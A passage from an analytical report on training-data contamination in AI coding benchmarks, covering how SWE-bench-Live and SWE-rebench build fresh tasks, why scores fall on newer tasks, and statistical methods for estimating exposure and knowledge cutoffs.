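| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% (130 of 174) | 76.3% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% (96 of 149) | 68.7% |

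Difficulty leaves about 7 points of the gap unexplained for GPT-4, about 11 for GPT-4o, and between 1.6 and 4.3 for the three 2025 models. Scores on random selections of this size would typically vary by about three points, so chance could explain the remaining gaps for the 2025 models, but probably not for the older two.

Difficulty does not account for the Java results. Filtering leaves larger shares of both hard and easy Java tasks, and the two roughly cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score, would be expected to solve about 16 of the remaining 58 tasks but solved 12.

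But time estimates measure difficulty only roughly. Developers may rewrite complicated or badly designed code sooner than other code, and fixes to such code would be harder to write than others in the same time band. Comparing the results with those of a capable model that had seen none of the fixes would settle the question, but most of the fixes predate 2023, and nearly all strong models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later.

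The shrinking gap also has two possible explanations. Wu and colleagues believe that newer models are better at solving unfamiliar bugs, which is plausible because they do much better on other tests. But newer models may also have trained on more pull requests, including those behind the supposedly clean tasks. Memorization would then raise scores on both groups of tasks, and the gap would close even if contamination had increased. In OpenAI's audit, models from late 2025 recited parts of old tasks, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

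In some kinds of work, familiarity with a codebase may help a model more than remembering a fix. Wu and colleagues also examined RepoBench, in which models complete code from real repositories. Models produced exactly the right code up to 60% more often when their training data included the repository.

### Why a model that cannot recite a fix may still have seen it

A model that trained on a pull request only once may be unable to recite the fix but may still remember a function name or have a sense of which approach works. Wu and colleagues decided against matching a model's output to the reference fix, partly because a model can remember the logic of a fix and express it in different code. Agents make the problem worse because they edit and test their patches many times before submitting them.

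Practice on a task during reinforcement learning can leave a model with even less memorized text to reproduce, because it need not have read the developers' patch. Its solution could look nothing like the reference and still depend heavily on training, which none of the methods that compare patches would detect.

The result also depends on the prompts. OpenAI let GPT-5 try different prompts over 15 turns because a model that reveals nothing in response to one prompt may answer another. OpenAI also chose target models that do not reason at length before answering, so its results may not apply to models that do. A failed attempt shows only that the model tested did not recite the fix under the prompts used.

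Models often fail to use fixes they have probably seen. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all of the top ten SWE-bench Verified entries failed, even though the fix was in the project's code at the training cutoff. In 16, the main problem was finding the right place to make the change. One Django task, which a programmer could finish in under 15 minutes, needed a single new line in a function that returns the name of a time zone. The leading agent edited a different function, in the code that connects Django to a database, and failed the task.

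## How do continuously refreshed benchmarks work?

Outsiders can rarely prove that a model has not seen a fix. Refreshed benchmarks are meant to avoid this problem by using fixes written after the model's developer gathered its training data. This requires a steady supply of new tasks, which people cannot build fast enough by hand. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that Multi-SWE-bench needed about a year and 68 expert annotators to produce 1,632 tasks.

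Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, created SWE-bench-Live by automating the collection of fresh GitHub tasks. A team at the cloud company Nebius did the same for SWE-rebench (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), as did a third project, SWE-MERA. All three keep the basic SWE-bench format.

### Finding suitable changes

In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for repositories written mainly in Python with more than 1,000 stars, and found 8,577. They kept the 2,609 that had over 200 issues and pull requests, over 200 forks (copies that other users make to work on), at least 60% Python code and an open-source licence. From these they took pull requests that changed the project's tests and resolved an issue created since January 2024.

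Badertdinov and colleagues first gathered about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, using GitHub Archive, a daily public log of activity on GitHub. These came from more than 30,000 repositories that had permissive licences and over 75% Python code. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a single issue, changed both tests and other code, and touched no more than 15 files, which left about 153,400. They set no minimum number of stars, so small projects can qualify.

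Isolating one change from others made at the same time is difficult. SWE-bench compared the code a contributor started from with the code after the merge. If other people's work was merged in between, the comparison could include it, and the hidden tests might then check features not described in the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues avoid this where possible by using the last commit on the contributor's own branch instead. This would matter a great deal for vLLM, where the comparison for a pull request open for a week could include more than 400 unrelated commits.

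### Building the environment

Before anyone can run the tests, the old version of the project has to work on a new machine. Many Python projects list the packages they need without specifying versions, and newer versions of those packages may break the code. Both teams store each working installation as a Docker image, a packaged copy of the project with all the software it needs, but they create the installations in different ways.

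SWE-bench-Live uses an AI agent called RepoLaunch for installation. The agent finds the files likely to explain the setup, picks a base image, then runs commands, reads the errors and tries again. A second agent works out how to run the tests and sends any serious failures back to the first. Zhang and colleagues route the installer through a filter that hides every package version released after the task's snapshot.

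In the original SWE-rebench pipeline, a language model wrote installation instructions and a script ran them. Badertdinov and colleagues grouped tasks by project version and gave the model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the installation files from the most recent snapshot in each group. The model wrote up to three recipes, each listing the Python version, packages and commands. If a recipe failed, the model could correct it after reading the error log. Once an installation worked, the team recorded the exact version of every package for later use.

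Generating installation recipes was cheaper than using an interactive agent and about as successful in a small trial. On 18 SWE-bench tasks, trying three recipes per task produced working installations for eight, the same number as one agent attempt per task. Across the full collection, the team got at least one task working in only 31% of repositories. The newer pipeline in *SWE-rebench V2* uses an interactive agent for setup, as SWE-bench-Live does.

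### Checking the tests and the task

Both teams run each task's tests with and without the reference fix, as SWE-bench's builders did. Zhang and colleagues repeat the process several times and discard tasks whose results vary. Because they run the project's wider test suite, their median task has 1,865 regression tests, along with one fail-to-pass test. Badertdinov and colleagues validate a task with the tests from the pull request, so they are more likely to miss damage elsewhere in the project.

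A task that passes these checks can still be unfair, because the issue may leave out something the tests require. SWE-bench Verified relied on people to find such problems. Badertdinov and colleagues instead trained a model on those people's judgments to predict whether an issue is clear, whether the tests are valid and whether the work would take over an hour.

The predictions are of limited use. The model's clarity labels were correct for 79% of the 413 validation examples, but always choosing the more common label would have been correct for 80%. The model was more accurate than this baseline on difficulty (81% against 76%) and on the tests (67% against 56%). Badertdinov and colleagues attach all three labels to their full collection of 21,336 tasks, but use only the difficulty label to choose tasks for the benchmark.

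The benchmark also requires that the reference fix change at most three files and contain at most 500 words, that the issue be in English and between 16 and 1,000 words long, and that no more than 50 tests go from failing to passing. It excludes tasks whose tests initially fail because a name does not exist yet, which would rule out the pylint task whose hidden tests import `get_annotation`. The first version of the benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories.

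In February 2026, the SWE-rebench team found a way to include some tasks of the kind it had excluded. According to the project's leaderboard page (SWE-rebench, 2026), certain tasks now come with the names and descriptions of the functions that the tests call. This makes larger tasks fairer, but it also gives the agent part of the design.

### Dates, splits and warnings

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench both select tasks by the date of the issue, which is normally earlier than the date of the fix, but they use the issue date differently.

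SWE-rebench compares each task's creation date with the day the tested model was released. If a model's result includes tasks created before its release, the leaderboard shows the result in red as potentially contaminated. A release date is public and falls after the end of training, so the rule does not rely on the developer's stated training cutoff. But it flags many results that are probably clean. For example, the GPT-5.4 version on the leaderboard dates from March 5, 2026, so a result that includes February tasks is flagged even if the model's training data ended months earlier. A new model will usually have red results until the team collects another batch of tasks.

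Zhang and colleagues set one starting date for all models. Their first release covers issues from January 2024 to April 20, 2025, spread fairly evenly over the period. They tested a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, among other models, so most of the tasks were older than that model. They describe the benchmark as resistant to contamination, and it is newer than SWE-bench, but a recent task may still predate a model's training cutoff. Anyone using the results has to compare the task dates with each model's cutoff.

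Refreshing a benchmark also makes it harder to compare models tested months apart, because they may have attempted different tasks. SWE-bench-Live has a smaller, fixed set called Lite, with 50 tasks from each month between October 2024 and March 2025. Lite allows direct comparisons, but all 300 tasks are now far older than current models. SWE-rebench sorts its tasks by month and lets readers choose a period. Models that the team no longer tests have no scores for newer periods, so readers can't see, for example, how Claude Opus 4.5 would have done on the tasks from February 2026.

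Publishing a split makes the tasks easier to train on. The team releases the Docker images for its leaderboard tasks, and some packages include the reference solutions. Nebius also uses this kind of pipeline to produce training data on purpose. *Meet SWE-rebench-V2* announces more than 32,000 runnable tasks in 20 programming languages for reinforcement learning.

### Who runs the models

A score depends partly on the program that connects the model to the code. On the Lite set, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 resolved 11.3% of tasks with the agent program OpenHands and 16.3% with another, SWE-agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.7% with both, but 11.3% with a third program, Agentless. They ran each combination once. Other teams can submit their own results to SWE-bench-Live, and each entry measures a model and a program together.

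The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself, using one simple agent that alternates between written reasoning and commands. All models get the same instructions and, where they support it, a 128,000-token context window. The team runs each model five times and averages the results. Using the same agent makes differences between scores easier to attribute to the models, though a model might do better with an agent designed for it.

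The leaderboard also lists commercial coding products for reference. On the February 2026 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 65.3% with the standard agent and 58.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. According to SWE-rebench, such products sometimes ask a question or wait for approval, which can end an automated run without a patch. The gap may therefore reflect the effects of running Claude Code unattended more than how well it works for a programmer.

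The team also changed the standard agent in February 2026, removing a worked example from the instructions and dropping the limit of 80 steps per task. A rise in scores between January and February could come from the new settings, the new tasks or better models.

### Size and recent scores

SWE-bench-Live started in May 2025 with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. A month later it had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories (SWE-bench-Live, 2025), and it has since reached 1,890 tasks from 223. Zhang and colleagues tested only Python at first but planned to add languages such as Java and Go. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands had the best result in their original experiments, 19.25%, but that result is too old to indicate what current models can do.

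SWE-rebench has grown from 294 leaderboard tasks to 860. Andriushchenko (2026), a member of the SWE-rebench team, published the larger set in June as *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* on the website of Harbor, a tool for running agent benchmarks.

The February 2026 split has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and the open model GLM-5 with 62.8%. The top 20 entries all scored between 58.0% and 65.3%. Opus 4.6 solved 34 tasks in all five attempts and another six at least once, but never solved the other 17.

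Such a small split cannot rank similar models reliably. The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points, but this measures only how much its score varies between runs on the same tasks. If the 57 tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error from the choice of tasks is:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 57) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because the models attempt the same tasks and the same ones tend to be hard for all of them. Even so, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by about half a task.

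The team has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports an update with 110 new Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, and results for newer models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 110 tasks, the same calculation gives an error of about 4.5 points. However, the oldest tasks in a batch may be more than two months old when it appears, so more tasks predate the newest models.

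SWE-rebench also now covers languages other than Python. Badertdinov (2026) published *SWE-rebench-07-2026*, a selection of 111 hard tasks from the July leaderboard. Only 20 are in Python, and the others are in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript.

### How many tasks come from ML projects?

Zhang and colleagues list every repository in their first release and put 26 of the 93 in a group called AI/ML. These 26 supply 279 of the 1,319 tasks, or 21%. But the group is broad enough to include a program that analyses Formula 1 races and a cryptocurrency trading bot, and its largest contributor is Haystack, a toolkit for building applications on top of language models. Software for building, training or tuning models accounts for 118 tasks, about 9% of all tasks in the release.

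The share seems to be smaller in SWE-rebench. Andriushchenko lists 860 tasks in no obvious order. Among 400 of them, only 13 (about 3%) come from software of this kind, while 16 come from a single program, sqlglot, which translates between database languages.

| Kind of project | SWE-bench-Live, all 1,319 tasks | SWE-rebench, 400 of 860 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Building, training or tuning models | 118: InstructLab 52, Keras 48, torchtune 14, LLaMA-Factory 2, two others 1 each | 13: Flax 3, litdata 2, sktime 2, six others 1 each |
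| Applications that use language models (largest contributors) | Haystack 64, Jupyter AI 13, LlamaDeploy 12 | LiteLLM 11, Haystack 7 |
| vLLM, SGLang, Megatron-LM and verl | 0 | 0 |

The boundaries are debatable, and including statistics packages would raise the count. The rest of the SWE-rebench list also contains some relevant tasks, such as one shown on Harbor from TRL, a Hugging Face library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Still, a model's overall score on either benchmark mostly reflects other kinds of programming. Someone interested in ML infrastructure would have to pick out the few relevant tasks, and a monthly split of about 50 tasks might contain only one or two.

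### What the automation leaves out

vLLM, SGLang and Transformers are popular, open-source and written largely in Python, so they probably passed the first search for SWE-bench-Live. Their absence from its first release suggests that they dropped out later, when the pipeline had to match pull requests to issues, install the software and run the tests.

Hardware is one likely reason. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with ordinary processors, where a test that needs a GPU would fail or be skipped both before and after the fix. If a change has no other new tests, nothing goes from failing to passing and the pipeline discards it. Badertdinov and colleagues do not mention a rule about GPUs either, but their standard environment starts with only basic tools, so their pipeline probably discards these changes too. Changes to GPU code and to communication between GPUs are therefore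 the least likely to be kept. A fix to how vLLM reads a user's request could still qualify, because its tests may run on an ordinary processor.

The size limits also exclude large changes. The median reference fix in SWE-Serve covers seven files, more than twice the maximum allowed in the original SWE-rebench benchmark. The stated rules of SWE-bench-Live include no such limit, but its median fix changes 24 lines in two files, compared with 553 lines in SWE-Serve. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live also require a linked issue, so they miss changes that developers propose without one.

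Changes that only make the software faster are hard to include even when the hardware is available. The old code already gives the right answers, so ordinary tests pass before and after the change. To turn such a change into a task, someone would have to write a test that measures speed and decide how much improvement is enough.

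## What does a lower score on newer tasks prove?

Suppose a model resolves 60% of the tasks from before its training cutoff and 45% of those from after it. This gap would show that the model had seen some of the older fixes, but only if the two sets of tasks would otherwise have been equally hard for it.

### The drops that researchers have reported

The best-known score drops come from short contest puzzles rather than repositories. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, each dated by its contest. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in September 2023, did far worse on problems that LeetCode published after August. The version without instruction tuning solved about 60% of the May problems and almost none of the September ones. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023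 onwards, which matches its stated training cutoff. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

Exposure is a convincing explanation here because the drop occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 Turbo, whose April 2023 cutoff precedes every problem, showed no comparable drop, so LeetCode's problems had probably not become much harder. But the Claude 3 models' scores didn't drop much either, even though their training data, with an August 2023 cutoff, could have included several months of the problems.

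In 2025, Badertdinov and colleagues made a similar comparison for repository tasks by running seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
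| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

Every model did worse on the newer tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But the order of the models hardly changed. Two neighbouring pairs swapped places, with a point or less between the models in each pair on the newer tasks. Xiao and Cheng (2026) found the same in a larger comparison, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. Their rankings of 47 models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. An old benchmark may therefore still rank models correctly, but a correct ranking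 is little help in judging how much AI development work a model can do, which requires an accurate score.

Zhang and colleagues, who built SWE-bench-Live, reported an even larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run in the OpenHands agent program with identical settings, resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live.

### What else changes between old and new tasks

Both comparisons use two different benchmarks, so the tasks differ in more than their dates. People checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their automatically collected tasks may be poorly described or impossible to solve from the issue alone. Such tasks would lower scores even for a model that had not seen either benchmark's tasks in training.

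The newer fixes can also be larger. The average reference fix has 103 lines in SWE-bench-Live, compared with about 33 in the original SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose reference fix changes fewer than five lines in a single file. It resolved fewer than 10% of those whose fix changes three or more files or over 100 lines, and none of those whose fix changes seven or more files. The difference in size alone could account for a good part of the gap.

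Unfamiliar projects probably account for less of the drop. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from eight of SWE-bench's own projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 22.96% of these and 18.89% of the rest. They take the difference as a sign that agents are overfitted to the SWE-bench projects, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three points between groups of this size. The comparison with SWE-bench Verified is more useful, because the model resolved 43.2% of tasks there and only about half that share of the new tasks from the old projects.

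The results by date within SWE-bench-Live also fit poorly with the contamination explanation. The model came out in February 2025, so it could have trained on fixes from early 2024 but probably not on those from 2025. Yet its resolved rate changed little from quarter to quarter, dipping slightly in late 2024 and recovering in early 2025. Contamination could still explain the lower score if SWE-bench's tasks are much more exposed than ordinary pull requests because so many people have copied and discussed them.

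Other benchmarks show that differences in difficulty can easily be mistaken for effects of exposure. *ChainSWE* (2026) tests agents on series of related bugs. In its highest-scoring setting, the average success rate was 65.9% on issues more than four years older than the tested model and 46.7% on issues less than a year older. Older fixes have had more time to spread through training data, but older issues may also be easier. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on compiler bugs fixed after their release, probably because fewer of those bugs were of medium or high difficulty.

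A model can score lower on newer tasks even when they are no harder, because its general knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed this with forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Something similar should happen with code. A month after its cutoff, a model still knows most of vLLM's functions by their current names, but a year later the maintainers will have renamed or moved many of them, and the model's score may fall even if it never memorised a fix.

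Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone cannot separate these causes. Applied to resolved rates, their result means that exposure could account for any share of a model's pre-cutoff score, from none to all. Testing the model on more tasks does not narrow this range. To narrow it, an analyst needs outside evidence of how the model would have done without exposure.

### Subtracting the drop of an unexposed model

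A second model can supply that evidence if its cutoff precedes both sets of tasks. It has seen none of the fixes, so any drop in its score must have another cause, such as harder tasks. Subtracting its drop from the exposed model's drop gives an estimate known as a difference in differences:

effect of exposure = (E_old − E_new) − (C_old − C_new)

E is the resolved rate of the exposed model, and C is the resolved rate of the unexposed model, called the control. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

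| | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Control | 50% | 43% | 7 points |
| Difference | | | 8 points |

The control suggests that the newer tasks are about 7 points harder, which accounts for part of the 15-point gap. That leaves 8 points for exposure, and subtracting them gives an adjusted score of 52% on the older tasks. A simple comparison without the control would attribute all 15 points to exposure.

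The control can be a weaker model, but the change in tasks must affect both models equally. A very weak control breaks this condition because its score is already too low to fall much. If it scored 6% on the older tasks and 4% on the newer ones, the estimate would rise to 13 points, even if the difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks stayed the same. Zhang and Stadie saw this happen in their forecasting data. With GPT-5 as a well-matched control, none of the five models they examined had a significantly positive estimate. When they replaced it with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for their main model rose, as they had expected.

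For coding tasks, the control's older cutoff also makes its knowledge of the codebase older, so the estimate may include the exposed model's greater familiarity with the project as well as its memory of particular fixes.

Suitable controls are scarce for old benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng looked for controls among 12 models, but nine of their 11 benchmarks were so old that every model could have been exposed to them. A larger set of 69 models added only a few old, weak controls, and on one benchmark the estimated effect changed from positive to negative when they weighted the questions differently. They got a stable result only from a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, with models of similar ability on both sides. SWE-bench Verified also has few suitable controls, because most of its fixes are older than any strong model's cutoff. A refreshed benchmark suits this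 method much better because new models' cutoffs keep falling between its older and newer tasks.

SWE-rebench's first results include two versions of DeepSeek-V3 that allow a nearly ideal comparison. DeepSeek released the first in December 2024, before any of the tasks from January or from March and April 2025 existed. The second, from March 2025, could have trained on the January fixes. The March version's resolved rate fell from 21.7% on the January tasks to 21.3% on the later ones, while the December version's rose from 19.1% to 21.9%. The estimated effect of exposure is therefore 0.4 + 2.8 = 3.2 points. But variation between repeated runs alone gives this estimate a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 2.5 points. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty, so the data can't distinguish a small effect from none.

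If no clean control exists, the analyst can look for a sudden change at the exposed model's cutoff. Difficulty and general knowledge should change gradually, whereas exposure to fixes stops more abruptly. The control may have seen all the tasks, as long as its own cutoff is far from that date. Zhang and Stadie applied this method to LiveCodeBench, using models with 2025 cutoffs as controls. Relative to those models, GPT-4o's score fell by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model's score fell significantly at any of the other five dates tested. This method gives much better evidence of contamination than simply comparing old and new scores, but it measures the effect only near the cutoff.

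The size of such a jump can overstate how much a model gained from seeing the outcomes. To check the method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes of the forecasting questions from one copy's documents. The copy that saw the outcomes had a jump of 0.052 on their scoring scale, though seeing them had improved its forecasts by only 0.024 on average. Part of the difference arose because most outcomes were "no", so that copy learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse.

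Researchers who can train a model themselves don't have to rely on dates, because they can choose which items to expose. *CleanScore* (2026) does this with question-and-answer benchmarks and compares the model's results on exposed and unexposed items. In one experiment, the extra training made the model about nine points worse in general, but this drop largely cancelled out in the comparison, which showed no detectable change where there was no contamination. Outsiders cannot run such an experiment on a finished commercial model.

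### When scores do not drop

A model can do equally well on old and new tasks even if it trained on the old material. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months. They tested eight models with training cutoffs inside that period. The models had probably trained on many of the older papers, yet their accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs.

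The result changed when questions stayed closer to the original text. The team removed words from the abstracts of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. By the main measure, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff than before it. For three other models tested on papers from an earlier study, the drops were 3.5 to 5.3 points. When the team had a model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, the clear drop for GPT-4o and GPT-4 disappeared.

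None of these tests shows which papers the models had trained on. The team therefore used OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, and chose 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. This supports the idea that rewriting makes memorised text harder for a model to use. The experiment did not compare scores by date, so it does not show whether OLMo 2's accuracy fell after its cutoff.

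If scores don't drop on newer questions, rewriting may have kept the models from using what they had memorized, in which case the scores are fair despite the exposure. Or the newer questions may have been easier, which would hide a real drop. *Test of Time* raises the second possibility because scores rose after the cutoff and the growing number of papers may include more trivial results. Both explanations could apply to repository tasks such as those in SWE-Serve, whose builders wrote new instructions. The new wording may be less likely to trigger recall of the original pull request, but the surrounding code and the reference fix are unchanged.

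A test based on dates compares tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, so it can also fail to detect contamination if the cutoff falls outside the test period. *PROBE* (2026), which examines whether agents find the same bugs that maintainers fixed, found no sign that agents favored bugs fixed earlier or later in its test period. But three of the models had no published cutoff and came out after the period ended, so they may have trained on all of the fixes.

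### How many tasks the comparison needs

Monthly splits are usually too small to show any of this. On SWE-rebench's 57 tasks from February 2026, the top score's standard error is about 6.3 points, more than twice the 2.6-point gap between first and sixth place. Running each model five times barely helps. Claude Opus 4.6 got the same result in all five runs on 51 of the 57 tasks, so averaging the runs lowers the standard error only to about 6.0 points.

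Comparing two months is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. With 57 tasks and similar scores in each month, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 6.3, or about 8.9 points. Zhang and Stadie, like Xiao and Cheng, treat 2.8 standard errors as the smallest reliably detectable effect, which is about 25 points here. The comparison would probably miss a 15-point gain from exposure.

Testing two models on the same tasks recovers some precision, because a task that both solve or both fail has no effect on the gap between them. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter:

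standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n)

Here d is the share of tasks on which the models disagree, g is the gap between their scores and n is the number of tasks. Suppose one model solves six tasks that the other fails and fails four that the other solves. The gap is two tasks out of 57, or 3.5 points, and its standard error is about 5.5 points. If the models were tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be about 8.9 points.

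Pooling months helps more, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Six months of this size would reduce it from 5.5 points to about 2.3. A difference in differences needs enough tasks on both sides of the cutoff. At the same rate of disagreement, the estimate of the invented 8-point effect above would have a standard error of nearly 8 points with 57 tasks on each side, and about 2.6 with 500.

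At 57 tasks a month, collecting 500 takes almost nine months. By then, the newest models may have trained on the earliest tasks. A general split may include only one or two ML infrastructure tasks a month, so collecting 500 of those could take more than 20 years.

Pooled results must also come from the same test conditions. SWE-rebench reported 37.9% for Kimi K2.5 on its January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on its February tasks. A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, rose from 43.8% to 57.4% and fell behind Kimi K2.5. The team changed its standard agent between the two months, so nobody can tell how much of Kimi K2.5's 20.6-point rise came from the tasks unless the team reruns the January ones.

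## How long does a new task stay unseen?

By the time a benchmark has collected enough new tasks for a precise score, newer models may have trained on the oldest of them. How long a task stays usable depends on when each model's training data ends, which is often hard to state as a single date.

### One model, several cutoffs

A developer's published cutoff may cover only pretraining. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, notes that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data runs to September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026. A vLLM fix from January 2026 is too new for the pretraining data but could be in the later data. Grok 4.6's supplemental training used data generated as late as June 2026. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

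Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025 and its training data in July 2025. The first release of SWE-bench-Live covers issues up to April 20, 2025, so its March and April tasks count as unseen only under the February date. The SWE-bench-Live team uses the more cautious July date and warns that Claude 4.5's training data may include answers. July is the right date for judging exposure, because a model can reproduce a particular fix from a period about which its knowledge is otherwise limited.

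According to *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra but gives August 6 as the latest collection date for some of the training data, four weeks before the model's release on September 3. The April date is therefore not a safe cutoff for the training data. The August date does not prove that Astra was trained on any code from the summer, though, because data collected then may describe much older events. The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 5, since Anthropic acquired some of the model's training data in the month of release, according to its training summary.

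SWE-rebench avoids the problem by counting from the model's release date. That date is a firm limit on the training data of an open model, because its published files do not change. It is less reliable for a model available only through the developer's service, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMLagBench*. Li and colleagues warn that a developer may update such a model without changing its name.

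### Where a model's knowledge fades

Outside researchers can estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated facts. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public around that time. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts level, slopes down and levels off again, and took the first month at the lower level as the boundary. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples to see how much the boundary depends on the choice of questions.

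| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

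Harder questions do not explain why the GPT models' accuracy declined. Between the first and last four months of its test period, Sol's accuracy fell by 46.8 points, while the accuracy of four older Qwen models, which could not have known any of the answers, fell by only 3.3. Li and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's stated cutoff dates are conservative. The evidence is good for Astra, whose boundary fell in June in 97% of the resamples, but weaker for Sol, whose boundary fell in June in only a third. When only the English questions were used, Sol's boundary fell in March, which would fit the stated cutoff.

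The decline can also be slow. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and levelled off eight months later. Its knowledge boundary was March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news, and August for economic data and policy. August was the latest month the method could return.

A model's knowledge can end at different dates for different sources, partly because of how developers collect web data. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a source, the date up to which it actually knows that source, often differs drastically from the reported cutoff. The paper attributes this to old pages in new web crawls and to problems with removing duplicates. A model with a reported cutoff in 2026 might therefore have seen many more copies of vLLM's code from 2024 than of the latest version.

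Pęzik and colleagues tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in knowledge. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a drop in September 2023, although OpenAI's declared cutoff is in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two, in February 2023 and December 2024, which they suggest may correspond to different phases of training. But Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models also had a drop in February 2023. Four developers are unlikely to have finished a training phase in the same month, so a more likely cause is the questions or web data the models shared. The method can also place a cutoff too early, because a model may refuse to answer questions about events in its training data. Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about news after its second drop.

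There is less evidence of this kind for code. Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden change in LiveCodeBench scores and found no clear drop for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 at its July 2024 cutoff (5.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.3 to 11.5). The drops were larger at two dates they had included as checks, in April and May (7.9 and 10.3 points). Zhang and Stadie suggest that the model had seen scattered solutions from that spring, but they do not claim to have detected contamination. Pęzik and colleagues found that the same model's knowledge of news dropped at the start of July, so its exposure to contest solutions may have declined a few months before its exposure to news.

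These methods measure when a model's knowledge of most things ends, but a benchmark builder needs the date after which the training data contains nothing relevant. If the measured date is later than the stated cutoff, that is a good reason to discard tasks dated between the two. An earlier measured date is a poor reason to keep tasks from before the cutoff, because the training data may still cover them. For example, Haiku 4.5's knowledge may be thin after February 2025, but its training data runs for another five months.

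Even an accurate cutoff date doesn't guarantee that everything after it is new. Wu and colleagues ran their repository test on 580 projects from RepoBench, all created in the last three months of 2023 and mostly after the reported cutoffs of the three models they tested. Between 68 and 82 projects tested positive, depending on the model. At the threshold they used, chance alone could produce up to about 29 positives. They attribute the result to new projects that reuse older code, structure or documentation.

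### How many tasks are left

Turning a merged fix into a task takes time, so the usable fixes are those merged after the model's cutoff but early enough for the builders to finish the task before the test:

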